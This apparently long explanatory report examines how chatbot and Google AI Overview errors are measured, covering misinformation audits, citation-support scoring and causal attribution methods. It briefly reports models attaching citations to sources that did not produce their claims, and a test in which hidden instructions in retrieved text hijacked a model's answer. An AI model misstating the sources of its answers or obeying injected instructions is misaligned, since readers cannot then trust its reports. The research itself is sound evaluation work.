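NewsGuard (2025) reported in September that chatbots had repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year before. But they had also stopped declining to answer, which they had done 31% of the time in 2024, so the share of debunks rose too, from 51% to 65%. Whether the chatbots had become worse depends on how much harm a refusal does. NewsGuard's broader "fail rate", which counts a refusal as a failure, fell from 49% to 35%.

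The monthly figures also fluctuate. The fail rate was 40% in June 2025 and 25% in July, and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) suggests that July may have had less breaking news. Each round tests only ten claims, so a single claim that every chatbot repeats adds ten percentage points. In NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026), 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, which is lower than the previous August but doesn't prove a trend.

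NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a related test from July 2026. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false claims spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies, and asked six chatbots with web access a neutral and a leading question about each. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. A response counted as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately at some point and reached the right conclusion. This rule is stricter than the monitor's, but the test had no malign prompts, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

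NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search results, which failed if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Chatbots left the falsehood wholly unchallenged less often than the search results did, while the AI summaries on search pages did so more often than the results. This baseline is useful because users would otherwise have read the links.

Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the leading and malign prompts on the grounds that real users have assumptions and agendas. Both can be right, because the test gives a reasonable idea of what happens when someone has already heard a rumour but can't show how often ordinary users receive false answers.

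### What a repeated falsehood leaves unexplained

Judging an answer against the facts also can't show why a chatbot repeated a claim. Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, report that six of 11 chatbots wrongly confirmed that flight data showed Chinese cargo planes taking military aid to Iran. The tracking company, Flightradar24, told NewsGuard that no such plane had entered Iranian airspace. But the *Telegraph* and News.com.au, which NewsGuard rates 75 and 100 out of 100, had both carried the story. The chatbots most likely copied the claim, and they would not have needed an unreliable outlet to copy it from. However, a chatbot that found no article and just agreed with the question would have received the same grade.

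Meta AI's answer to one of NPR's questions is harder to classify. NPR asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, and Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never published it; pro-Russian sites had spread a video that impersonated the magazine. The model may have repeated the error of a page that presented the video as genuine, or it may have misread an accurate fact-check.

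NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in failed answers from Anthropic's Claude than in its successful ones. The bad pages may have caused the failures, but both could also result from a lack of reliable coverage. When few reliable outlets have covered a rumour, a search tends to return more state-aligned pages, and the model has less material to refute it. NewsGuard acknowledges in an audit of voice assistants that differences between products are hard to explain because the companies do not disclose all their data and processes.

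The test is also limited because every claim in it is already online. A chatbot that repeats one of these claims has rarely invented it, so the results do not measure how often chatbots invent claims. A chatbot can give a wrong answer even when a correction exists. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several models both before and after it published its own articles on the claims.

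### Questions without a settled answer

SimpleQA and NewsGuard's monitor both avoid disputed questions, such as whether a tax cut raised growth, although people often ask such questions. An evaluator can still judge an answer about the tax cut against the facts by scoring its settled claims, such as the cut's size and the date it took effect, but the score then omits what the user most wanted to know.

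In breaking news, a question may have an answer that nobody has established yet. On the first day of a rumour, "I can't confirm this" may be the best available reply. SimpleQA would count that reply as not attempted, which is better than a wrong answer, whereas NewsGuard would count it as a failure to debunk. SimpleQA's rule suits a system that nobody has to rely on in a hurry, while NewsGuard's suits one that people use to check rumours, provided that the evidence to refute them already exists.

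### Requiring both truth and support

Because a test of truth and a test of support each pass answers that the other fails, some evaluators require an answer to be both true and supported. For the five-claim answer about Castle Bridge, with the engineer still lacking a proper citation, the scores are:

| Opening year in the answer | Year on the cited page | True | Supported | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
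| 1931, from the page | 1931 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1913, from the page | 1913 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1941, invented | 1931 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1931, from memory | 1913 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The joint score is the strictest of the three, and it suits readers who want answers that are right and easy to check. It is much less useful for finding faults, because a system scores 0.60 whether it copies a bad page, invents a date or correctly ignores a bad page.

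How an evaluator combines the two tests also matters. Oumi, a company that makes tools for building AI models, found that 39% of the Google AI Overviews it assessed both answered the question correctly and had support for every claim. An overview could meet both conditions if it gave the right opening year but also repeated a false weight limit from a cited page.

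## The view that an answer should be judged by what produced it

Suppose an answer system wrongly states that Castle Bridge opened in 1913 and cites a local history page that gives the same year. Although the error looks copied, the model may have learned the wrong year in training, written it from memory and then attached a page that happened to agree. In that case, correcting the page would not correct the answer.

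When a false answer matches a page, it passes a test of support and fails a test of truth, whether the system copied the error or invented it. On a third view, telling these cases apart requires finding out which input made the model write the answer, which is called causal attribution. The experiment by Rashkin and colleagues showed that agreement between an answer and a page is poor evidence that the page caused the answer.

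The origin of a claim also affects later answers. Suppose two systems say that a bridge is open and cite the same highways notice, but the first relied on the notice and the second answered from memory. If the county then closes the bridge and updates the notice, the first system will report the closure, while the second may go on saying that the bridge is open.

### Corroborating and contributing sources

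*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two meanings researchers give to "attribution". Corroborative attribution finds sources that support a claim. It depends only on the texts, so the same pages would corroborate a sentence whichever model wrote it.

Contributive attribution finds sources that influenced the model. Worledge and colleagues define it for training data, by comparing the model with one trained on everything except the source. In their example, a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. A training page contributed to that answer if, without the page, the answer would have been "at least 3,000 kilometres", but not if it would have been "3,475,000 metres", which means the same thing.

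Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, apply the idea to the text that a model reads when it answers. This is much cheaper, since an evaluator can delete a passage and run the same model again without retraining it. They point out that a misread passage should show up as a cause of the claim, whereas a claim from memory should have no cause in the text. An evaluator who also checks for support could therefore sort false claims as follows:

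| Source with a strong effect on the false claim | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A passage that makes the same false statement | Faithful repetition |
| A passage that makes a different statement | Misreading |
| None | The claim came from model memory |

These distinctions are the best reason to take the third view seriously.

### Citations attached after the fact

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the cited document supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it. This is a stricter use of "faithful" than agreement with a source. They call it post-rationalization when a model answers from memory and then looks for a document to cite.

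To test for it, they used Command R+, which Cohere had trained to write answers with citations. The model answered questions from five Wikipedia passages. They then took a short phrase that the model had cited, usually two to four tokens long, added it to the end of a different document and asked again. A phrase such as "Emperor penguin" at the end of an unrelated document gives no information about penguins, so a model that cites the document for it is probably matching words.

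When they added the phrase to a random document, Command R+ cited that document in 12% of cases (116 of 936). The rate was 57% for documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else. The paper's abstract reports that "up to 57%" of citations were post-rationalized, but this is the highest rate in a test designed to provoke the behaviour. It does not mean that 57% of ordinary citations are attached after the fact.

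In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead. On three question sets based on Wikipedia, 9% to 15% of citations moved in this way, and on a set based on other web pages, 3% did.

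As a control, the researchers ran the model on the same passages without the added words. This control matters most when the words go into a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence. Without the added words, all the answers cited that passage, because the researchers had chosen passages that the model already cited. With the words added, 79% to 90% of answers cited it somewhere, so that figure does not by itself show widespread post-rationalization.

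Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained from the same model by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Two moved their citations about as often as the original model, and the third did so slightly more often. The agents received fixed passages and could not run their own searches, so the result might differ in normal use. But the training did not reward accurate citation, so there was little reason to expect an improvement.

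These experiments show that a few words can change which passage a model cites, but they don't show that the claim came from memory. The model still had the passage about Heath Ledger, and may have read the answer there and then cited the wrong passage. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that once the words are in the cartoon summary, a model that cites it could be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

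### Removing a source

A more direct test is to remove a source and see how much less likely the claim becomes. Language models assign a probability to each token given everything before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole claim. The effect of a source is then:

effect = log *p*(claim with all sources) − log *p*(claim without that source)

Suppose the model gives "1913" a probability of 0.90 when it has all its sources. If removing the local history page lowers this to 0.88, the effect is log(0.90/0.88), or about 0.02, and the page made almost no difference. If the probability falls to 0.05, the effect is log(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9. The model is 18 times less likely to produce "1913" without the page, which strongly suggests that it copied the date from there.

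Removing one source at a time takes one extra run for each source, which is slow if every sentence counts as a source. ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed, needs fewer runs:

1. Choose a random set of sentences to keep, with each possible set equally likely, and delete the rest.
2. Calculate the probability that the model would still write the original claim, without generating a new answer.
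3. Repeat this, for example 32 times, with a new random set each time.
4. Convert each probability *p* to log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear model better.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present. The weight of each sentence is its score.

The fitting method, called LASSO, pushes most of the weights to zero. This is reasonable because a claim usually depends on only a few sentences, and it lets the method work with fewer runs than there are sentences. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences, two of which accounted for most of the answer.

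Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with questions about Wikipedia articles and summaries of news stories. With 32 runs, removing the sentences it picked out affected the answer at least as much as removing those chosen by simpler methods, such as similarity of meaning. They also hid instructions in the text to hijack the model's answer, and ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. This is encouraging for finding a single bad passage, although an instruction that takes over an answer is an unusually strong cause.

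### Editing a fact in the source

Removing the page can fail to reveal that the model relied on it. If the model also learned in training that the bridge opened in 1931, it may still write 1931 without the page. An evaluator can instead change the date on the page to 1934 and ask again. An answer of 1934 shows that the model used the page, and 1931 shows that it relied on training.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested six open models of up to 14 billion parameters. They took numbers, mostly dates, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, and replaced each with a false value throughout the passages. In one case, the edited passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, and the model wrote that Apple released it on "June 29, 1967". In another, the passages gave 1866 for the start of the Seljuk Empire, but the model still gave the correct date, 1037,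 while citing two of the passages.

By this test, the share of claims that came from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest model to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Among the five Qwen models, the largest had the highest rate, 13.3%. In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages, so a citation gave almost no indication of which of the two a claim had come from.

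The rates also depend on how large the edit is. For two Qwen models, the share of claims that kept the original value was:

| How far the researchers moved the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model might read a page carefully and still reject an absurd date, so the test partly measures good judgement. Small edits reduce this problem, which makes the first row the best estimate of how often the models relied on memory.

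An incomplete edit can also spoil the result. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so the original year remained visible in headings such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this reduced the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model gave both the false date from the passages and the true one, and added that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues had not planned for this response and counted it as an answer from the passages.

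Abbas and colleagues then asked whether an ordinary test of support could have identified the claims from memory. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from the passages. Guessing scores 0.5, and a standard entailment model averaged 0.51. They conclude that tests of support cannot detect such claims even in principle, because a model answering from memory picks a page that agrees with the claim.

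That argument is sound for ordinary answers, where the page and the model's memory give the same information, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The entailment model was given the edited passages, which no longer contained the dates in the claims from memory. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 claims from memory cited a passage containing its date, whereas 96.5% of the cited claims from the passages did. Searching for the year would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, so the entailment model failed at a task that was possible.

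ContextCite also did no better than guessing at this task, with an AUROC of 0.507 on Qwen2.5-7B. The comparison assumes that the editing test is correct, and the two methods measure slightly different things. Removing a page measures how much it adds to the probability of a claim, while editing it shows whether the answer follows the page or the model's memory when the two conflict.

The editing test covers only values that appeared in both the answer and the passages, so it can't measure how often models invent values that are on no page. An evaluator could still use it on a suspected copy by changing 1913 to 1915 on the local history page and checking whether the answer changes too.

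### Reading the model's internal signals

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for the cause of a claim in the computation itself. One technique, relevance propagation, starts from a token in the model's output and works backwards through the layers. At each layer it divides the credit for the token among the inputs, keeping the total the same. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this technique to trace each part of an answer to earlier text. It found that hallucinated parts depended more on what the model had already written and less on the passages it had received. This is consistent with a model plausibly continuing its own sentence when it should be drawing on the source. The researchers trained a detector on this pattern, but it is a tendency and does not prove the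 cause of any single error.

Another technique, activation patching, copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another to see whether the output changes. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) used it to study what makes Llama-3.1-8B add a citation. The model received a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", in one run and an irrelevant one in the other. Citation depended heavily on whether the name in the question, here Uganda, also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer, Kampala, mattered less than van Dort and Heuss had expected. They conclude that a model can choose its citation through a shallow process that runs alongside the writing of the answer. This would explain why adding a few words was enough to move citations in the earlier experiments.

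A model's internal signals can also be misleading. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that attention weights, which show how strongly a model draws on each earlier token, were a fairly good guide to influential sentences in Llama-3-8B but a poor one in Phi-3-mini.

Abbas and colleagues looked for a signal that would show, without editing the passages, when a claim came from the model's memory. The best signal was how much the passages changed the model's certainty about the disputed number, with an average AUROC of 0.79. But this mostly shows whether the model could already produce the right value without the passages. Qwen2.5-7B could do so for 220 of the claims, yet it still followed the edited passages in 191 of those cases. Claims from memory were so rare that a warning label based on the signal would have been wrong more often than right for every model.

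### Following an error back through several steps

In a long conversation, the immediate cause of an error may be text the model wrote earlier. Removing that text would show that it contributed to the error, but not where it came from. The same problem arises when a system condenses its source pages before answering and introduces a new mistake. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses the term "attribution laundering" for treating agreement with condensed text as support from the original sources.

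*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces a claim back through the messages that led to it. The method scores how much each earlier message influenced the claim and keeps up to three. If the model wrote one of these, the method repeats the process for that message. If one is the result of a tool, such as a database search, the method goes to the message that requested the search. Each trail ends at a message from the user, at the system's instructions, or after eight steps.

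In the Tokengeist example, an airline's assistant tells a customer that travel insurance will give a full refund. A single round of attribution points to the preceding message, which confirms the cancellation but does not mention insurance. Tokengeist traces the promise further back, to the model's earlier decision that the customer was eligible. That decision rested on the customer's health reason for cancelling and on an insurance record in the booking. If the refund promise were false, a reviewer could check whether the record was wrong or the model had misread it.

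Tang and colleagues tested Tokengeist on 3,970 claims, some of them false, from 685 conversations. It found 82% to 94% of the original sources, compared with 11% to 38% for a single round of attribution. It was also better at finding where a false value had entered the conversation. However, language models had written the reference answers, with some human checking. Unlike a test in which researchers insert a known fault into a multi-step system, this one could not establish what had caused each claim.

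*HART* (Liang, 2026) traces a false statement in an answer to evidence about that statement. It labels the type of error and the mechanism that supposedly caused it, and searches about 35,000 documents for the evidence. For errors by two open models, its first result matched the evidence in the dataset 80% and 75% of the time, compared with about 10% for a standard keyword search.

HART could help correct the claim that Castle Bridge opened in 1941 by finding the county record that gives 1931. But the record did not cause the error, and HART doesn't test whether any input did. Its labels for mechanisms are also less informative than they seem. The program that assigns them was right 83% of the time, but labeling every error "fabrication heuristic" would have worked about as well, since 84% of the errors in the dataset had that label.

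### Duplicate pages, closed products and training data

Removal tests can fail when two pages contain the same error. Suppose that a tourist site has copied 1913 from the local history page, and that the system retrieves both:

| Pages the model receives | Probability of "1913" |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 |
| Local history page only | 0.88 |
| Tourist site only | 0.88 |
| Neither | 0.05 |

Removing either page alone has an effect of about 0.02, so each appears irrelevant, but removing both has an effect of 2.9. An evaluator who tested one page at a time would conclude that the model had invented the date, even though both pages contain it.

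*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examines a procedure for building test sets that hides one part of a page at a time, looks for the part on which the answer depends most, and discards ambiguous cases. The procedure kept 68% of the questions whose answer appeared once on the page, but only 37% of those with a second copy. Tests built this way therefore contain too few questions with repeated answers, which are the cases where hiding text works worst.

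ContextCite handles duplicates better because it sometimes removes both copies. With the probabilities above, a linear model fitted to all four combinations would give each page a substantial weight of about 2.6. But if five pages contained the same error, random removal would eliminate all five only once in 32 runs. The method is therefore weakest on widespread errors, which are the ones most people are likely to encounter.

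Commercial products are also harder to test, because someone outside the company usually can't see the full retrieved context, delete a page from it or run the same model again. Abbas and colleagues note that the probabilities their detection method needs are not available from the leading closed models. Tokengeist can use an open model to analyse a conversation that a closed model wrote, as Tang and colleagues did with GPT-4.1, but this measures how the text influences the open model, which may differ from how it influenced the closed one. An outsider can also publish a planted falsehood, such as the made-up disease bixonimania, and see whether products repeat it. This can show that a page influenced an answer, but it doesn't explain existing errors. The company can run all these tests, so judging answers by their causes is far more practical for it than for independent auditors.

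Readers also have less need than engineers to know where a claim came from. Abbas and colleagues argue that a page that did not produce a claim lacks "confirmatory power", which is true if the question is how the model reached its answer. But a reader who wants to know when Castle Bridge opened can rely on the county's records, even if the model wrote 1931 from memory and added the link to them afterwards.

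A claim from a model's memory may also have been copied. Suppose an answer gives the year 1941, but no retrieved page contains that year and removing pages doesn't change the answer. The model may have confabulated the year, or its training data may have included a bad page that gave 1941.

Telling these possibilities apart under Worledge and colleagues' definition would require retraining the model without the suspect page. That would be extremely expensive for a large model, and duplicates would cause the same trouble as before, since a model trained on ten pages that give 1941 might still learn it from nine after one was removed. Researchers have developed methods that estimate a training page's effect without retraining, but Worledge and colleagues warn that these can pick out pages unrelated to the answer's content.

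## Whether Google's AI Overviews invent claims or repeat the web

Outsiders can't run the removal and editing tests on AI Overviews, so they have to work from the finished answers and their links. But Google has said publicly where it thinks the errors come from, and several groups have since collected thousands of Overviews, so outsiders can test part of that explanation.

### Google's explanation

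In May 2024, soon after Google launched AI Overviews for everyone in the United States, some included advice to eat rocks and to use glue to stick cheese to pizza. Google replied that Overviews "generally don't 'hallucinate'", because the model works with the search ranking systems and shows only information that top web results back up. It said errors occur instead because the system misinterprets the question or a nuance of language on a page, or because the web has little good information on the subject.

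Google was therefore denying confabulation while admitting to misreading and to repeating poor pages. Outsiders can check whether an Overview's links support what it says, but it is much harder to check that errors are rarely inventions, because a claim the links don't support may have come from a source outsiders can't see.

Google also said that Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the older boxes that show an answer extracted from a web page. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) later examined 1,508 searches about baby care and pregnancy. When both boxes appeared on the same page, they gave inconsistent information in 33% of cases. If those were all real contradictions and the two features were equally accurate, each would be wrong in at least about a sixth of the cases where both appeared, so matching featured snippets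 would be a modest standard.

### Rocks and glue

According to Google, practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and hardly any serious page discussed the question. A maker of geological software had republished a satirical article about it on its website, and the Overview "faithfully linked" to that page. The advice about glue came from a discussion forum, and Google attributed the error to sarcastic and "troll-y" posts there.

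Both answers were misreadings, because neither page, read fairly, supported the advice. Google's word "faithfully" suggests repetition, and the wording of the rocks answer did match its page, but the page was satire and its writer was not really recommending rocks. The rocks are the harder case, because the software company's website gave less warning of a joke than a humour magazine would have. If the forum user had sincerely recommended the glue, the same post would have produced the same Overview, but the error would have been faithful repetition.

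Google limited satire and user-generated content in AI Overviews, and stopped showing Overviews for some nonsensical questions. How an error is labeled matters less for fixing it than one might expect, because these changes keep bad advice away from the model whether or not its author was joking.

The label matters for measurement. A judge model that compares an answer with a page sentence by sentence could easily mark advice to eat rocks as supported by the page. An audit of support might then count the two best-known AI Overviews errors as successes.

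### Oumi's test for The New York Times

At the newspaper's request, Oumi ran SimpleQA's 4,326 questions through Google Search in October 2025 and again in February 2026. Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3 between the two rounds. Oumi's program took a screenshot of each Overview, converted it to text and followed the links. Oumi then used GPT-5 to judge whether the Overview answered the question correctly, and HallOumi++, its own unreleased model, to judge whether the cited text supported each claim.

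*How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a Miami Herald article, gives the figures in the first two rows below. The third row follows from them.

| | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Overviews with the correct answer | 85% | 91% |
| Correct Overviews that their links did not fully support | 37% | 56% |
| Overviews both correct and fully supported | 54% | 40% |

Oumi reports that 39% of Gemini 3's answers were correct and fully supported, and that the cited sources supported 67% of individual claims. So the answers became both more accurate and harder to verify.

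This doesn't necessarily mean that Gemini 3 invents more. As on FACTS Grounding, a longer answer is more likely to fail even if each claim is as well supported as before. Oumi publishes no claim-level figure for Gemini 2 that would show whether Gemini 3 does invent more.

Its check of the judge was also small, covering only 25 accurate Overviews. Human reviewers found no false positives and about 3% false negatives in the judge's verdicts. These rates presumably refer to claims within the Overviews, since 3% of 25 is less than one, but 25 Overviews are too few to rule out a much higher error rate.

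There is some independent evidence about a related judge, the public version of HallOumi. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used it on health Overviews and had people label 100 of the same statements. The people found support for 67% of them and HallOumi for only 54%. HallOumi++ may well be better, but if it is even partly as strict, the true share of supported claims in Oumi's test was above 67%.

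Google told the newspaper that the study had "serious holes", because SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. SimpleQA's makers estimate that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty, which could explain up to a third of the 9% of answers marked wrong. These errors hardly affect the support figures, which need no reference answer. The complaint about unusual questions applies to both the accuracy and support figures. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on Google's corrected version are within about three points of each other, but this doesn't address that complaint. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds the objection that the test does not show whether people would have done better with ordinary search results.

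### The wrong answers that reporters examined

A few of the wrong answers have known sources and look like misreadings of them, which fits Google's account fairly well. When asked the year Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organisation's website, which lists him among 165 inductees, but said there was no record of his induction. The Decoder reports that when asked which river runs west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, Google found the right tourism website but named the Neuse instead of the Little River.

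Google gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in 1986. Google linked to three pages: a Facebook post with no date, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. The model most likely copied the wrong date from Wikipedia.

An error about the death of the wrestler Hulk Hogan is harder to explain. An Overview stated that there were no credible reports of his death, directly above a *Daily Mail* headline about it. The model may have relied on training data from before he died, or on an old page that denied a rumour.

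The clearest case of Google repeating a bad source started with a deliberate falsehood. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post that ranked him first at a made-up hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota. The Miami Herald reports that a day later, Google named him first among tech journalists known for eating hot dogs and cited his victory. Since Germain had invented the championship, the answer almost certainly came from his post.

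Journalists chose these examples, however, and neither they nor Oumi reports how many of the wrong answers had each cause. The journalists may also have favored entertaining cases, such as the hot-dog championship, over dates that appear in no source.

Overviews also seem to draw much of their information from the pages they retrieve. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time without search. The comparison with the Overviews' 9% is rough because the tests differ, but an Overview that mostly ignored its pages would probably have been wrong more often.

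### A larger audit with everyday searches

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, avoided Google's complaint about unrealistic questions by taking theirs from Google Trends. Over 40 days in March and April 2026 they ran 55,393 trending searches, of which 7,583 produced an Overview. A judge model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the Overviews into claims and compared each one with the full text of all the pages that the Overview cited. It reached a verdict on 98,020 claims:

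| Verdict | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear support | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners*, as a cited page states |
| Support in vaguer terms | 4.4% | The Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m., which cited pages only imply |
| Cited pages conflict | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film, but one page gives 2023 |
| A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon, but a page describes a flyby |
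| No cited page mentions the claim | 7.0% | Coachella tickets are available on AXS |

The last three rows make up the headline figure of 11.0% "inconsistent" claims. Every claim had support in 41.9% of the Overviews, and fewer than half of the claims had support in 2.7%.

The Artemis claim looks like a misreading, and presumably so do many of the contradicted claims. Any inventions would be among the 7.0% of claims that no cited page mentions, but that figure is not a rate of invention. The Coachella claim, for example, may be true. The model could have learned it in training or read it on a page that it didn't cite. Xu and colleagues did not check which claims were true.

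Two annotators tested the judge on 100 verdicts, 20 for each label. They agreed with it on 98, including all 60 verdicts of conflict, contradiction or absence, so the judge probably made few mistakes in finding 11% of claims inconsistent. The test was weaker at detecting unsupported claims that the judge had passed, because only 20 verdicts represented the 82,933 claims with "clear" support. The annotators thought the judge was too generous on one of those 20. If that claim had no support, and 5% of all "clear" verdicts were wrong in the same way, the inconsistent share would be about 15%. The program that extracted the claims also missed roughly one fact in six, so those facts were never checked.

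Other problems push the 11% figure up. In the climate category, only 48.2% of claims had support, because most of those searches asked about the weather. Google took the temperature from a live feed, and the crawler read the cited forecast page hours or days later, when the temperature listed had changed. Searches about school closures had the same problem. But climate accounts for only 128 Overviews. If they were of average length, leaving them out would lower the 11% by less than one percentage point.

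Unread social media pages could affect the result more. Xu and colleagues did not collect the text of sites such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, which received 14.2% of the citations. About 60% of the claims they marked as absent or contradicted came from Overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the share of inconsistent claims would fall to about 5.3%, which the researchers present as a lower bound.

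That calculation is too generous under the audit's definitions. A claim that one cited page supports and another contradicts belongs under "cited pages conflict", which still counts as inconsistent. If the unread pages support only the claims that no other page mentions, the share falls to about 6.7%. Either way, the audit contradicts Google's statement that Overviews show only information backed up by web results, unless Google counts results that it does not cite.

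### Why the audits disagree

Oumi found no support for 33% of claims, and Xu and colleagues found none for 11%. Agnoli and colleagues ran 3,611 health questions through Google in September 2026 and found no support for 53% of the cited statements they could check. After they corrected for HallOumi's strictness, the figure fell to 43%, with a margin of error from 31% to 55%.

| | Oumi | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
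|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Obscure facts | Trending searches | Health, often long and detailed |
| Text checked | Cited fragments | All pages the Overview cited | Pages cited for the statement |
| Judge | HallOumi++ | Grok 4.1 Fast | HallOumi |
| Unsupported | 33% | 11% | 53%, or 43% after correction |

Many of Google's links lead to a particular passage, or fragment, which the browser highlights. Oumi kept only Overviews whose links all led to fragments, and used those fragments as the source. Suppose a link highlights the sentence "The council approved Castle Bridge in 1928", and the next sentence on the page says that the bridge opened in 1931. If an Overview says the bridge opened in 1931, the page fully supports the claim but the fragment doesn't. Oumi's method would count the claim as a hallucination, while Xu and colleagues' method would count it as clearly supported.

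This may not account for the gap, because Agnoli and colleagues also read whole pages and found even less support than Oumi did. The contrast is sharpest on health, where Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of claims, their highest figure for any topic, though from only 74 Overviews.

Agnoli and colleagues' questions were harder, as they suggest, but support in their sample fell only from 52.2% for the simplest questions to 46.3% for the most complex. Difficulty would have to matter far more between the studies than within this one to explain the gap. The strict judge explains about ten percentage points, and the way claims were matched to pages probably explains some of the rest. Xu and colleagues let any page in an Overview, about eight on average, support any claim in it. Agnoli and colleagues looked only at the pages attached to each statement, as a reader does when following the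 link beside a sentence.

Overviews also have more sources to draw on for trending searches than for obscure facts. More than half of the Overviews collected by Xu and colleagues were about sport or entertainment, and dozens of news sites will have reported a match score. No study has changed the text, the judge and the questions one at a time, so we don't know how much of the gap each explains.

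Even a perfect comparison would not show what text the model received. Oumi assumed that the model received the cited fragments with their page titles and addresses, but acknowledges that Google may have given it other text from those pages, or other sources. This happened in the weather searches, where the temperatures came from a feed and not from the cited page. Such a claim looks invented in both tests, even though the model copied it.

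The opposite mistake is also possible. The model may have received only the sentence about the council's approval and written 1931 from memory. Since the date appears elsewhere on the page, someone checking the whole page would wrongly conclude that the model got it from there.

Agnoli and colleagues give an example of why a claim missing from the cited pages may not be invented. A parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, and the Overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised. This is familiar folk advice, so the model is very unlikely to have invented it. It could have learned it in training or found it on an uncited page.

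### Whether Overviews cite worse pages than search does

If Overviews rely on poor pages, repetition is a more likely cause of their errors. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran more than 11,000 queries from locations around the world in 2024 and 2025. They found that Overviews cited fewer high-credibility sites and more low-credibility ones than ordinary results did. The credibility ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that rates news sites, and covered only 18.7% of the references in Overviews and 20.8% of the ordinary results. The researchers also merged the "medium" and "low" ratings, so some sites in the low-credibility group are merely inconsistent.

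Xu and colleagues found the reverse, that Overviews cited more highly rated sites than the other links on the same page. The cited sites averaged 0.732 and the other links 0.645, on a scale from 0 to 1 where Reuters scores 1.0 and Facebook about 0.4. They suggest that the coarser ratings used by Aral and colleagues may explain the disagreement. But when they repeated their comparison with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings for factual reporting, the cited sites still scored higher, by 0.696 to 0.590, so the choice of ratings can't be the main reason.

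A better explanation may be that the studies compared Overviews with different things. Xu and colleagues counted 308,407 links on 7,583 results pages, or about 41 per page, and 41.4% of those links led to social media and other user-generated sites. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) used the traditional list of results, which had only nine or ten links per page, and found that 13.4% came from social platforms, compared with 8.5% for Overviews. Overviews still do better in that comparison, but by far less. When Xu and colleagues limited their comparison to sites that a second set of expert ratings also covered, the advantage on their own scale almost disappeared, at 0.835 against 0.827.

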